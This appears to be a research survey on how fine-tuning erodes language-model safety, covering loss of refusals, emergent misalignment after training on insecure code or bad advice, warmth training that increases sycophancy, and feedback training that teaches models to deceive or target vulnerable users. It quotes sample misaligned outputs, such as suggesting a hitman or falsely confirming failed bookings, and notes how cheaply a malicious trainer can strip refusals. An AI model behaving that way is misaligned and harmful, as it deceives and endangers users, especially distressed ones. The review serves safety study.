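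The experiments support the first condition but hardly test the third. In two small models, from the Llama and Qwen families, sensitivity was concentrated in a few directions. The team fine-tuned both models on seven datasets and calculated how much the resulting weight changes overlapped with those directions. When training could change every weight, the overlap was usually larger for the dangerous data. On a harmfulness scale from 1 to 5, the Llama model scored 1.11 before fine-tuning, 1.38 after training on 100 maths problems, 3.65 after bad medical advice and 4.51 after openly harmful examples.

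With low-rank adaptation, a method that trains a small add-on and needs less computation, overlap was not clearly related to harmfulness. More importantly, the score measures only where the weights ended up, so it can't distinguish a path that curved into the sensitive directions from one that went straight there. Measuring the curvature itself would have taken too much computation, so the most original part of the theory has not been tested directly.

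### A refusal signal that loses out

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, studied the accidental loss of safety behaviour in models with seven and eight billion parameters. They propose that safety training mainly connects a model's recognition of a harmful request to refusal, and that later training disturbs this connection, which they call safety routing, but leaves the recognition intact.

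The team fine-tuned a Llama 3.1 model on everyday instructions with harmless answers. It also tested two versions that it had first given extra safety training. The table shows the percentage of harmful test requests that each version answered.

| Version of Llama 3.1 | Before | After 100 examples, all weights | After 100 examples, low-rank | After 5,000 examples, low-rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
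| As released | 6.2% | 75.4% | 2.4% | 44.8% |
| 256 extra safety examples | 0% | 85.7% | 24.5% | 58.8% |
| About 10,000 extra safety examples | 0% | 59.6% | 11.0% | 31.2% |

These losses are much larger than those in the 2023 experiments with ordinary data, probably in part because the team used rougher training, which also did more damage in 2023. Low-rank training gave considerable protection against accidental loss with 100 examples, but it does little when the training is meant to cause harm. In 2023, it removed Llama's refusals as effectively as full training did when the examples were harmful.

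A few unusual examples in harmless data may happen to conflict with safety and can make accidental loss worse, but they aren't necessary for it. When Guo and colleagues used the 100 examples that conflicted least with safety, the share of harmful replies still rose above 52% for every version of the model.

They then read the model's internal activity after each layer as though that layer were the last, to see which first word the model was heading towards. In the damaged model, the signal for refusing still grew stronger from layer to layer, but the signal for complying grew earlier and ended up higher. Copying the final layer's activity from the safe model into the damaged one restored 96.9% of the preference for refusing. This result is less impressive than it sounds, because only the conversion into words comes after the final layer, so copying that layer's activity was bound to carry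 over nearly the whole effect. Copying the activity of earlier layers had less effect, which is more informative.

The best evidence that the model still recognises harmful requests is how easily refusals come back. Ten safety examples returned the rate of harmful replies to zero after training on 100 harmless examples, and 50 did so after training on 5,000. Forcing the damaged model to begin its reply with an apology cut the rate from 59.6% to 2.1% in the version with the most safety training, and from 85.7% to 34.9% in the version with 256 extra examples. This fits well with the idea that safety training is shallow. These fixes would help a company that noticed the problem, but not if the person who holds the weights wants the model to be harmful.

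General ability suffered much less than safety, as the paper says, but the released Llama model's score on a broad test of knowledge still fell from 68.6% to 55.0%, which a company would probably notice. The curvature theory also fits poorly with the measurements. Springer and colleagues place safety in sharply curved directions, where small changes to the weights do a lot of damage. Guo and colleagues found that safety training made the model roughly a hundred times less sharply curved in this sense across most layers, and that sharpness returned in the final layers during later training. Both teams agree that a few directions account for much of the sensitivity, but they disagree about whether small weight changes can easily damage the safety of a newly trained safe model.

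### Does safety have its own place in the weights?

If safety occupied its own set of directions in the weights, a developer could protect those and let customers train the rest. There is some evidence that safety is separate in this way. Springer and colleagues cite an experiment in which removing a particular 3% of the weights destroyed a model's safety, while removing a random 3% had a negligible effect.

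In *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) looked for directions in the weights that were specific to safety in five Llama and Qwen models, and did not find them. They identified the directions in which safety training had changed the weights most, fine-tuned the models on either 20,000 maths problems or 4,000 harmful examples, and kept only the part of each change that lay along those directions. If the directions were specific to safety, they should have mattered much more for the harmful training. Instead, keeping them increased both maths accuracy and harmfulness more than keeping random ones did. In a small Qwen model, keeping half of the directions, chosen in this way, gave 55% accuracy at maths and a harmfulness score of 1.92 out of 5, which is only slightly higher than the 53% and 1.78 from a random half.

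In the reverse experiment, the team trained the models on maths problems with harmful examples mixed in, then deleted the part of the resulting change that lay along the supposed safety directions. This made the models less harmful but also worse at maths. The changes from harmful training also overlapped more with those from maths training than with the reversal of safety training.

Ponkshe and colleagues argue that this is compatible with the finding of a single direction for refusal, because the two claims differ in strength. A researcher can find a direction that controls refusal in one model at one moment, but this doesn't show that the direction is used only for refusal or that it stays the same after further training.

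The same distinction reduces the conflict with the curvature theory, which requires safety to depend heavily on a few directions but allows other skills to depend on them too. Someone who wants to damage safety only needs to find directions that affect it, while a developer who wants to lock safety in place needs directions that affect nothing else, which the search did not find. Other experiments did locate small safety regions in the weights, but Ponkshe and colleagues report that, in those same studies, freezing the regions during fine-tuning was not enough to preserve refusals.

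The study looked only for linear directions, in models of at most seven billion weights, so safety could still be represented separately in a more complex way. But it covers both deliberate and accidental loss of safety, since the team trained models on purely harmful data as well as on mixtures. Neither kind of training left a distinct trace that a developer could remove.

### The cost of keeping safety

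In *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025) analyse two strategies mathematically to find what a well-meaning trainer gives up by trying to preserve safety.

One is to mix safety examples into the new data and give them a weight $\lambda$ in the training. Safety then holds up better when $\lambda$ is larger and when the examples resemble those the developer originally used, which are often secret. The price is a loss of skill at the new task, for which the paper proves an upper limit:

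$$\text{loss of skill} \;\le\; \lambda \sum_{x} \hat{D}(x)\, D\big(\hat{\mu}(x) \parallel \mu_f(x)\big)$$

The sum runs over the inputs $x$ that occur in both the safety data and the task data. $\hat{D}(x)$ is how common $x$ is in the safety data, and the last term measures how far the answer the model learns from the safety data, $\hat{\mu}(x)$, differs from the one it learns from the task data, $\mu_f(x)$. If the two datasets share no inputs, the sum is zero, and safety and task performance need not conflict.

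The other strategy is to keep the new weights within a fixed distance $\epsilon$ of the old ones. The loss of safety is then at most $\epsilon$ times the steepest rate at which safety can fall near the original weights. This needs no safety data, but it limits how much the model can learn.

These results are all upper limits on the losses, so they don't prove that any loss is unavoidable, despite the word "fundamental" in the title. The experiments also didn't test safety directly. The team trained a Llama 2 base model on a general collection of instructions as a stand-in for safety training, then measured how well the model kept those earlier lessons, not whether it refused requests. In this setup, the predictions held. Training on computer code, which had little in common with the earlier instructions, caused the smallest loss of skill. Keeping the weights close to their original values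 preserved the earlier lessons but held back new learning.

By this reasoning, a company that builds a coding assistant has a fairly easy task, while one that trains a chatbot on conversations about illness or distress has a harder task. Many messages from the chatbot's users resemble those that safety training covers, and the two sets of data may call for different answers. The theory does not help against a malicious trainer, because both strategies depend on the trainer wanting to keep the model safe.

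## What training on bad advice does to the rest of a chatbot's behaviour

Unlike removing refusals, training on bad advice can give a chatbot new harmful behaviour. A model trained to give wrong answers about car repairs may start recommending crimes to people who ask about money. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, meaning broad harmful behaviour that appears after training on one narrow kind of bad example. It matters for people at risk because the model's maker doesn't have to foresee every harmful reply. Someone who trains a chatbot only on wrong answers about health could end up with one that also harms users who ask about a marriage or a debt.

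### Insecure code and unrelated questions

The best-known demonstration used computer code. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests with answers. Each answer contained only code with a security flaw, and neither the request nor the answer mentioned the flaw. Afterwards the model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time.

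The team then asked the trained model eight questions unrelated to programming. In these, the user is bored, wants to make money quickly, is fed up with their husband, or asks what the model would do as ruler of the world. GPT-4o scored the answers for harm and coherence, and the team dropped the incoherent ones. About 20% of the trained model's answers were misaligned, compared with 0% for the original. One suggested hiring a hitman to kill the husband, and another said that AI should enslave humans. GPT-4.1, a later OpenAI model, gave misaligned answers about half the time after training.

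Training on secure code did not have this effect, so code in itself was not the cause. The effect was also absent when the user had asked for the same insecure code, for example to teach a security class. Only the apparent purpose of the answers had changed. Betley and colleagues therefore suggest that the model learns the intent the answers imply, which looks like sabotage when a flaw is hidden from the user and like help when a teacher asked for it.

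This control now looks weaker. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, trained GPT-4.1 on the version with the educational purpose and found significant misalignment when the test questions contained cues from the training data. The benign purpose had mostly confined the behaviour to certain contexts rather than preventing it.

Betley and colleagues also compared their insecure-code model with one trained to comply with harmful requests. The compliant model rarely gave harmful answers to innocent questions. The insecure-code model gave them more often but still usually refused openly harmful requests, so it would have looked like the safer of the two if judged only by how often it refused.

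### Wrong answers in a single field

Someone building a chatbot to mislead sick people would more likely train it on bad advice than on insecure code. For *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight fields: health, law, education, careers, personal finance, car maintenance, maths and science. They also had it write a correct, an obviously wrong and a subtly wrong answer to each question. The team fine-tuned separate copies of GPT-4o on each set of answers and tested them on 44 other questions. About ten of these concerned health, and four came from vulnerable users, such as someone who thinks she is pregnant and whose partner has stopped replying. The team counted an answer as misaligned only if it showed an intent to harm or control people, or promoted illegal or unethical acts.

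Training on wrong answers caused broad misalignment to a similar degree whichever field the answers came from, while training on correct answers never did. When a user asked the model trained on wrong car advice for ten quick ways to make money, it listed robbing a bank first.

Training on subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment on average than training on obviously wrong ones. Scoring may explain some of the gap, because models trained on obviously wrong answers more often gave absurd or satirical replies, which the grader classed as incoherent. Even if the effects were equal, the subtly wrong answers would be worrying because they are harder to catch. They contained more technical detail and looked respectable, whereas a reader or a filter can easily catch advice never to see a doctor. Models trained on the subtly wrong answers were also less likely to recommend crimes or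 talk nonsense, so users would have less reason to become suspicious.

In 2025 Turner and colleagues found the same effect in open models, which they trained on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless advice about extreme sports. Betley and colleagues give their highest misalignment rate as 40%. According to Wang and colleagues, a model with 14 billion weights reached that rate while 99% of its answers stayed coherent. The effect appeared in Qwen, Llama and Gemma models, the smallest of which had half a billion weights. Training a very small add-on was enough to produce it, so repeating this doesn't require a leading company's model or computers.

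Loss of safety training can't be the whole explanation for this broad misalignment. Wang and colleagues tested a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests. Before training on bad advice, it scored 7% on the misalignment test, partly because it sometimes suggested suicide to a vulnerable user, but it was not broadly harmful. After training on wrong answers, it became about as broadly misaligned as the ordinary version given the same training.

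### The persona explanation

Wang and colleagues propose that the model already contains the harmful character before fine-tuning. In pre-training, a model processes text by and about all sorts of people, including villains, and learns to continue each in the appropriate voice. Fine-tuning on bad advice then reinforces whatever makes the bad answers more probable. Strengthening a malicious character does this for all 6,000 examples at once, so it reduces the training loss quickly. However, the character is also malicious on subjects other than cars.

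The team looked for such a character using a sparse autoencoder, a second, smaller network that breaks a model's internal activity down into separate features, only a few of which are active at any moment. Theirs had 2.1 million features. The team kept the 1,000 whose activity on the 44 test questions rose most after the model was trained on wrong answers.

A rise could be a mere side effect, so the next step was to intervene. Each feature corresponds to a direction $d$ in the space of the model's internal activity, and steering replaces the activity $x$ with

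$$x' = x + c\,d$$

A positive $c$ strengthens the feature and a negative one weakens it. The team looked for features that made the original GPT-4o misaligned when strengthened and made the misaligned models behave better when weakened. They limited the strength so that no more than 10% of answers became incoherent. Of the ten features that stood out, the most powerful was most active on passages of toxic speech by morally questionable characters, and the team named it the "toxic persona". Several others responded to sarcasm or satirical bad advice.

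Changing the features changed the behaviour in both directions, which is good evidence that they help to cause it. A further experiment supports the claim that the character existed before the training. The team rewarded a reasoning model, o3-mini, for giving wrong answers, without showing it any examples to copy. A reward is a single number and can't convey how a villain behaves in general, but the model still became broadly misaligned. In its written reasoning before answering, it sometimes referred to taking on a "bad boy" persona.

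The toxic persona doesn't explain all of the bad behaviour. Strengthening it made GPT-4o recommend more illegal acts but did not make it less accurate, while strengthening one of the sarcasm features did cause factual errors. For a patient, the factual errors may well be the greater danger. Models trained on different fields also had different mixtures of active features and different faults.

### Why the broad change is easier to learn than the narrow one

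It is still odd that a model should become harmful in general when all its training examples are about one subject, such as medicine. A model that gave bad medical advice but was otherwise normal would also fit the examples. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, 2026) reports that experts failed to predict the broad result in a pre-registered survey.

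Soligo and colleagues showed that the narrow solution exists, but they had to push the model towards it. They added a penalty to the usual training loss, using the measure of difference between two sets of probabilities that also revealed how shallow safety training is. In outline,

$$\text{total loss} = \text{loss on the bad advice} + \lambda\, D(p_{\text{new}} \parallel p_{\text{old}})$$

where $p_{\text{old}}$ and $p_{\text{new}}$ are the original and the fine-tuned model's probabilities, and $\lambda$ sets how much the penalty counts. Applied to text on other subjects, a penalty of this kind makes it costly for training to change the model's behaviour there, so the bad advice has to stay in its own field.

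The general solution was more efficient than the narrow one, achieving a lower loss on the training data. It was also more stable, since disturbing the model's internals degraded it less. And it had more influence on how the model predicts the kind of text used in pre-training, which suggests that it was already useful to the model. This fits the persona explanation well. Fiction and internet forums contain many people who are malicious about everything and very few who are malicious only about medication, so a model has had much more practice predicting the general type. To give bad advice on only one subject, the model must also learn to check the subject each time.

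This effect helps an attacker who wants to cause as much harm as possible. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) describes it as an easy path for bad actors to misalign a model "across the board". But it hinders an attacker who wants to stay unnoticed, because users and app developers will soon drop a health chatbot that praises dictators.

### How far the harm spreads

The harmful behaviour spreads unevenly across questions. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, trained six models on insecure code or on bad advice, in 12 combinations, and tested them on 822 questions that real users had put to chatbots. Before the training, they measured how close the original model's internal activity on each question was to its average activity on the training data. The closer a question was, the more harmful the trained model's answer tended to be, with an average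 correlation of −0.73 between distance and harm. This figure somewhat overstates the link because the team used whichever layer of each model gave the strongest correlation, but many other layers showed the same pattern.

By this account, a chatbot trained on bad medical advice should do most of its harm to people who ask for advice, and less to people who ask for a translation. The form of the training data matters as well as its subject. When Li and colleagues rewrote bad medical advice as computer code, or insecure code as advice, without changing the content, the rate of misaligned answers fell by about half on average.

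Li and colleagues take this as evidence against a general evil persona. Models they had simply instructed to be evil showed no consistent link between distance and harm, though the comparison is rather messy because the link was strongly negative in one of these models and strongly positive in another. They also dispute the claim, made by Soligo and colleagues among others, that different kinds of harmful training all converge on one direction in the model's internal activity. A model trained on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.5% of the time. Blocking that model's own harmful direction reduced this to 1.3%, but blocking the direction from a model trained on insecure code raised it to 15.3%.

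The disagreement matters less for chatbots that give harmful advice, because the directions for bad medical and bad financial advice were very similar. The direction for code was the exception, and anyone training a harmful companion or health chatbot will probably use conversations rather than code.

### Mixing in ordinary conversation

Most companies that fine-tune a chatbot would include plenty of ordinary conversation, and this can suppress the effect. For *Activation Oracles* (2025), a study of how to read a model's internal activity, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues trained six open models on an even mix of bad advice and ordinary chat. Only one, a Qwen model trained on risky financial advice, became markedly misaligned, with a misalignment rate of 18% (± 8 points). The other five behaved almost normally outside the subject of their training. Karvonen and colleagues attribute this to the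 ordinary chat, but all six models were trained on it, so the experiment doesn't show how they would have behaved without it.

Mixing chat into the training data is not a dependable remedy. Epifano (2026), in *Correct, Don't Delete*, also trained a model on equal parts bad medical advice and chat, and 28.5% of its answers were misaligned. That was a larger and older Qwen model, tested on 56 questions instead of ten, and any of these differences could have affected the result. Wang and colleagues mixed wrong answers with correct ones from the same field and found mild misalignment once a quarter of the health answers, or three quarters of the code answers, were wrong.

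A low rate of misaligned answers on standard questions can also be misleading. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mix of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversation. On the standard questions, it stayed below 0.4% misaligned answers even when 90% of the data was insecure code. When the team asked for answers in a format resembling the training data, the rate was 22.3% with only 20% insecure code. Similarly, after later training on up to 10,000 helpful conversations, a model could pass the usual test and still give misaligned answers when a cue appeared. This conditional behaviour was not designed, but someone could deliberately train a model to give harmful advice only to some users.

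### Does the effect hold up?

The evidence for emergent misalignment is usually a single percentage, often based on eight questions, with another model judging the answers. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that research on this and related kinds of misalignment needs stronger evidence before anyone relies on it to make decisions about releasing or regulating models. They list unclear concepts and fragile datasets among its faults.

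*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) goes further and questions whether the phenomenon is robust. Rao, Gong and colleagues trained one Qwen model, with 14 billion weights, on 6,000 financial questions that each had a risky and a sound answer. They used the risky answers first, then the sound ones, then the risky ones again, and also ran the cycle starting with the sound ones. At regular intervals during training, they asked the model the usual eight questions 50 times each.

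Training on risky advice made the model broadly misaligned, as in earlier work. Training it on about 40 sound answers then seemed to reverse this, and the misalignment did not return even when the team resumed training on risky advice. But this apparent immunity came from the length of the answers. The sound answers were much longer than the risky ones, and when the team cut them to a similar length, the model could become misaligned again.

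Turner and colleagues had reported that the small add-on they trained changes direction abruptly around the time misalignment sets in. Rao and colleagues also looked for this sign inside the model and saw one such turn, but it did not coincide with the change in behaviour. In later rounds of training, the direction wavered whether the model was getting better or worse.

These results give good reason to distrust reports of quick and lasting cures, and to distrust that particular internal sign. But the team did reproduce the broad harm caused by training on bad advice, and the paper states that the effect is not absent. The paper's summary says that rapid recovery "largely" disappeared once the lengths matched, but the results it describes mainly concern the lasting resistance to further bad training. One model and eight questions are also a narrow basis for a general conclusion.

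Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, provide a broader test. They trained eight open-weight models on 13 datasets known to cause the effect and used 3,202 test items covering eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, dangerous content and sycophancy, which is telling users what they want to hear. They left out items from the field of the training data, so that bad medical advice from a model trained on bad medical advice would not count. For nearly every dataset they also trained a twin model on the same questions with good answers, and these twins hardly changed. If a model behaves badly at a rate $r$ before training and $r'$ after it, its score is

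$$\Delta = \frac{r' - r}{1 - r}$$

which is the share of the remaining room for bad behaviour that training has filled. A model that goes from 20% to 60% scores 0.5.

The average scores ranged from 0.565 for a Ministral model to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, with no clear relation to size. Llama-3.3-70B scored 0.306. The two newest models scored lowest, which is encouraging, but both results have caveats. The add-on used for training reached only part of Qwen3.8-27B because of that model's unusual design, so a different method might have changed it more. Gemma-4-31B averaged just 0.079 but scored 0.425 for deception, a serious change that the average doesn't show. The study found many such cases. Among pairs of models with identical rates on the usual eight questions, 68% differed by more than 0.2 on at least one kind of behaviour.

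The study used only one training run for each combination of model and data, and other models, two this time, again did the judging. Even so, the results make it hard to dismiss emergent misalignment as an accident of one dataset or one list of questions. They also suggest that a given model's behaviour is hard to predict without testing that model.

### Which bad examples do the damage

Not all bad advice has the same effect in training. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, worked with about 5,900 examples each of wrong advice on cars, careers and education, mostly using OLMo 3, an open model with seven billion weights. They estimated how much each example contributed to misalignment. The simpler of their two methods compares the change to the weights that example $m$ calls for, $g_m$, with the change that would make harmful answers to the test questions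 more likely, $g_h$:

$$\text{influence of } m \approx \frac{g_h \cdot g_m}{|g_h|\,|g_m|}$$

A value near 1 means that training on the example pushes the model almost directly towards harmful answers, and a value near 0 means that the training has little relation to them.

To check this estimate, the team removed examples and retrained the model, 12 times for each test. When the model was trained on all the wrong career advice, about 45% of its answers were misaligned. Removing a random fifth of the examples made almost no difference. Removing the most influential fifth lowered the rate to about 40%, and removing the least influential fifth raised it to almost 55%, presumably because the remaining examples were worse on average.

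The estimates were therefore informative, but the result is discouraging for data cleaning. A developer who found and deleted the worst fifth of the examples would still have a badly misaligned model, probably because so few examples are enough to cause misalignment. A random 5% of the data, about 300 examples, produced slightly more misalignment than the full set.

The influential examples also differed from model to model. Estimates from repeated runs of the same model agreed well, with correlations of 0.75 to 0.85, but estimates from different models agreed only moderately on car advice and sometimes disagreed outright on careers and education, so a list of the worst examples for one model would be a poor guide for another. Paulo and colleagues found that the influential examples were somewhat more often overconfident and plainly wrong, but neither property explained much, and they say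 they have no convincing hypothesis about what these examples have in common.

### Correcting bad answers instead of deleting them

If deletion does so little, a developer who finds bad advice in the training data could replace it with good advice instead. Epifano compared the two approaches using a dataset of 6,849 pieces of bad medical advice and as many ordinary conversations. Epifano picked a quarter of the bad answers at random, then either deleted them or replaced each with a correct answer of similar length written by another model. The table shows the average percentage of misaligned answers over three training runs.

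| Share of bad answers treated | Deleted | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.5% | 28.5% |
| A quarter | 26.8% | 19.5% |
| Half | 26.3% | 14.1% |

Correcting a quarter of the bad answers cut misalignment by about a third. Deleting them instead lowered it by 1.7 points, a change that could be due to chance, given only three runs. Deletion probably did less because it left more than 5,000 bad answers, when a few hundred were enough to cause misalignment in Paulo and colleagues' work, and because every remaining medical answer was still bad. A model that always gives harmful medical advice fits that data perfectly, but it doesn't fit the corrected data, where a quarter of the medical answers are good.

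Correcting bad answers seems to help because of the new content, not just the new wording. Epifano had a tenth of the bad answers reworded with their errors intact, and the rate did not fall. Deleting a quarter of the bad answers and adding correct answers to different medical questions lowered it to 23.1%, so some of the benefit comes from good medical advice in general. Correction also lowered the rate more than deletion did, by 14.9 points with bad financial advice and by 5.1 points on a Gemma 4 model with 12 billion weights. The Gemma result shows that the newer model families are also susceptible.

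Training on correct answers can also repair a damaged model. Epifano took the models with a rate of 28.5% and trained them briefly on the 1,712 corrected answers, which lowered the rate to 2.4%. Training on the same number of ordinary conversations, with answers of similar length, lowered it only to 14.9%. Because the lengths were matched, this result is more trustworthy than the quick cure that Rao and colleagues discredited. The quality of the models' medical advice remained about ten points out of 100 below the original model's.

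A company that finds bad advice in its data, or a developer who suspects a problem with a downloaded model, could use either method. But Epifano did not test the corrected or repaired models with cues from the training data, so they may still behave harmfully in ways the standard questions don't trigger.

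## Training that harms distressed users in particular

A chatbot trained on bad medical advice gives it to anyone who asks. Training can also make a chatbot worse mainly for some users, and people in distress are easy to single out because they often say how they feel. The weights are the same for everyone, but each reply depends on the conversation so far and sometimes on a stored profile of the user. If training changes only the replies to messages that show signs of distress, most users will never notice.

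Distressed people may already fare worse with an ordinary chatbot, so a study has to separate the effect of training from that. If $e$ is the share of replies that are wrong or harmful, the extra damage that training does to distressed users is

$$\big(e^{\text{after}}_{\text{distressed}} - e^{\text{before}}_{\text{distressed}}\big) - \big(e^{\text{after}}_{\text{others}} - e^{\text{before}}_{\text{others}}\big)$$

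Suppose training raises the rate of harmful advice from 20% to 32% for distressed users and from 15% to 22% for others. Both groups are worse off, but the increase is five points larger for distressed users.

### Agreeing, overlooking and steering

A user might write that they hardly sleep, that nobody would miss them, and that they plan to stop taking their antidepressants. A chatbot that agrees too readily would call stopping a good decision because the user has already made it. One that overlooks risk would offer sensible sleep tips and ignore the remark about not being missed. One that steers users towards harm would suggest something harmful the user had not proposed, such as keeping all this from their doctor.

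A single reply can agree with the user, overlook a risk and steer the user toward harm, and a judge that scores only how harmful the reply is will not distinguish these behaviours. They probably have different causes. Training a model to please people can produce agreement, and a model can overlook risk because it lacks skill, but steering usually occurs only if something in the training demonstrates or rewards it.

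Ordinary chatbots overlook risk fairly often. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examined real conversations, including 69 cases in which a user expressed suicidal thoughts. The chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4% of these cases. They acknowledged the user's painful feelings in 66.2%, so at least roughly one reply in ten acknowledged those feelings without discouraging self-harm or pointing to outside help.

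*A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) used simulated users and scored chatbots' replies from 1 (no concerning behaviour) to 10 (clearly harmful). Users with a mental-health vulnerability received significantly worse replies than a psychologically healthy adult with the same six kinds of intent. Replies were worst when users glorified extreme states, relied on the chatbot emotionally, or wanted permission or help to do something risky. This doesn't show that the chatbots treated users differently because they were vulnerable. People in trouble say more things that are dangerous to agree with, so a chatbot that was equally careless with everyone would still score worse with them.

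### Training for warmth

Makers of companion apps want their chatbots to sound caring. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested the effects of training for this. They told GPT-4o to rewrite ChatGPT's replies in 1,617 real conversations in a warmer style without changing the facts. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o and four open-weight models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families on the rewritten conversations.

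The team put questions with known answers to the original and the warm models. Some came from medical exams, and others covered general knowledge, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. Warmth training increased errors on all four tests, from 4.9 percentage points on general knowledge to 8.6 on medicine. (The paper's summary speaks of increases of 10 to 30 points, which presumably describes the worst combinations of model and question, since the averages are lower.)

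The team then added a sentence about the user to each question, to see whether the damage depended on who was asking.

| What the user added | Extra errors after warmth training, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 |
| Admiration for the model, or deference to it | 5.2 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A false belief | 11.0 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

Sadness therefore added about 4.5 points to the damage, the difference that the formula above measures. Anger and happiness had no clear effect. The figure for a false belief with an emotion comes from a separate calculation, in which the rise for plain questions was 6.8 points. In the paper's example, a user says they are feeling down and think the Earth is flat. The original model corrects them, while the warm model expresses sympathy and tells them they are right.

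Fine-tuning can damage a model whatever the data, so the team also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, curt style. These models ranged from 3 points worse than the originals to 13 points better, which suggests that the warmth caused the damage. Warm replies were shorter, but allowing for length only reduced the average effect from 7.4 to 7.0 points. Asking for warmth in a system prompt had a similar but weaker and less consistent effect.

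The warm models still refused harmful requests about as often as before, and all but the smallest kept their general abilities, so a company that checked only those two things would have passed them. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that warm language and evasion go together in human writing, because people soften hard truths to protect a relationship, and that the models learn both. This resembles the persona explanation of emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one habit also strengthens other traits of the type of speaker who has it.

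The study measured agreement and factual error, and mostly did not examine the personal advice that companion apps give. People may seldom mention being sad when they ask a factual question, in which case the figures overstate the problem. But a real companion app might train on far more intimate conversations than the study did. The warm models were least reliable when users expressed both sadness and false beliefs, so the practical concern is a sad user with a mistaken idea about their own treatment.

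### Staying warm without giving in

Cheung and Yang (2026), in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, suspected that the problem came from the training conversations, where a warm reply nearly always goes along with what the user wants. They rewrote conversations to make the users blunt and sceptical while keeping the replies warm and calm. They then trained four small models on the rewritten conversations and compared them with models given ordinary warmth training. The table shows how often each version complied with 300 harmful requests when the training conversations came from mental-health support.

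| Model | Original | Ordinary warmth training | Blunt users, calm replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 51.0% | 74.0% | 66.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 59.3% | 61.0% | 52.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 95.3% | 60.7% | 34.0% |
| SmolLM3-3B | 39.3% | 25.0% | 8.0% |

The new method did better than ordinary warmth training in every comparison, but the Qwen model still complied more often than it had before any fine-tuning. The Llama result is weak evidence that the method preserves refusals, because that model rarely refused to begin with.

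Results with general conversations were more mixed. On a second set of harmful requests, Qwen complied 37.7% of the time after the new training and 32.1% after ordinary warmth training. SmolLM3 complied with 18.0% of the main set when only the users' messages were rewritten, and with 42.3% when the replies were also made warm. Both versions gained equally in warmth, so rewriting the replies made SmolLM3 less safe without making it measurably warmer. The Qwen and Mistral models needed the warm replies to become warmer, because rewriting only the users' messages left them slightly colder than before.

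The counting method also makes the models look somewhat safer than they are. Cheung and Yang counted refusals by searching for stock phrases, so an apology could be enough for a reply to count as a refusal. One of the paper's examples of a warm refusal contains an apology, a claim not to understand a violent request, and an offer to help if the user explains it.

Ibrahim and colleagues found that models still refused harmful requests after warmth training, whereas several of Cheung and Yang's models refused fewer of them. This may be because Cheung and Yang changed the weights in much larger steps. Neither of their tests involved a sad user with a false belief, so we don't know whether a model trained on their conversations would tell such a user the truth. Ibrahim and colleagues propose training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as a skilled therapist might give. That seems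 closer to what such a user needs.

### Training on users' approval

A company can train a model by rewarding whatever replies its users like, instead of writing good replies for it to copy. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tried this with simulated users. In one scenario, a user tells a chatbot therapist about a problem such as gambling, drinking or anger. A second model plays the user and rates the reply from 1 to 10. Training makes replies like the best-rated ones more likely and replies like the worst-rated ones less likely, and the cycle repeats.

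The team started with a Llama model that gave sound advice. When every simulated user rewarded encouragement, the model learned within a few rounds to encourage gambling or violence. Not all real users reward encouragement, so the team then made most of the simulated users prefer honest advice. The remaining few, whose profiles described them as gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, still rewarded encouragement. Even when these were only 2% of users, the model learned to encourage their harmful habits while advising everyone else properly.

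It may seem odd that such a small minority could have this effect. Suppose encouraging a bad habit gains $g$ rating points with a susceptible user and loses $l$ points with anyone else, and that a share $p$ of users are susceptible. If the model can't tell them apart, encouragement raises its average rating only when

$$p\,g > (1-p)\,l$$

If $g$ is 2 and $l$ is 3 (invented values), a model that can't tell which users are susceptible would produce a net gain only if more than 60% of them were. A model that can tell gains $g$ from each susceptible user and loses nothing on the others, so targeting susceptible users produces a net gain however few there are.

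The profiles made this easy because they made it fairly obvious who was gullible. The team removed that hint in follow-up experiments, in which half the users were susceptible. The model learned even faster when the only difference between the groups was whether they liked red or blue. When the groups had no profiles and opened with identical messages, the model had to find the difference during the conversation and made more mistakes, behaving harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of those with the others.

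Average scores conceal this kind of targeting. If a model harms a share $h_s$ of susceptible users and a share $h_o$ of others, its overall rate is

$$p\,h_s + (1-p)\,h_o$$

With $p$ at 2%, $h_s$ at 90% and $h_o$ at zero, the rate is 1.8%. A standard test may show an even lower rate because its questions don't come from users with the telltale traits. On tests of sycophancy and toxic language, the model trained with 2% susceptible users scored no worse than the original.

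Mixing in safety examples, up to three quarters of the training data, did little to reduce harm in the therapy scenario but improved the model's scores on the standard tests. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations helped more, but it could backfire. In a booking scenario, a chatbot had learned to tell users that a failed booking had succeeded. With filtering, it stopped lying but learned to talk users out of booking.

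In the therapy scenario, the model mostly agreed with users, since they already wanted to do the harmful thing. In another scenario, users were undecided about something such as trying gambling. The model learned to steer them by leaving out the drawbacks, which made the simulated users much more likely to go ahead. Williams and colleagues concede that this scenario was unrealistic, because the users were set up to enjoy the result and reward the model for it.

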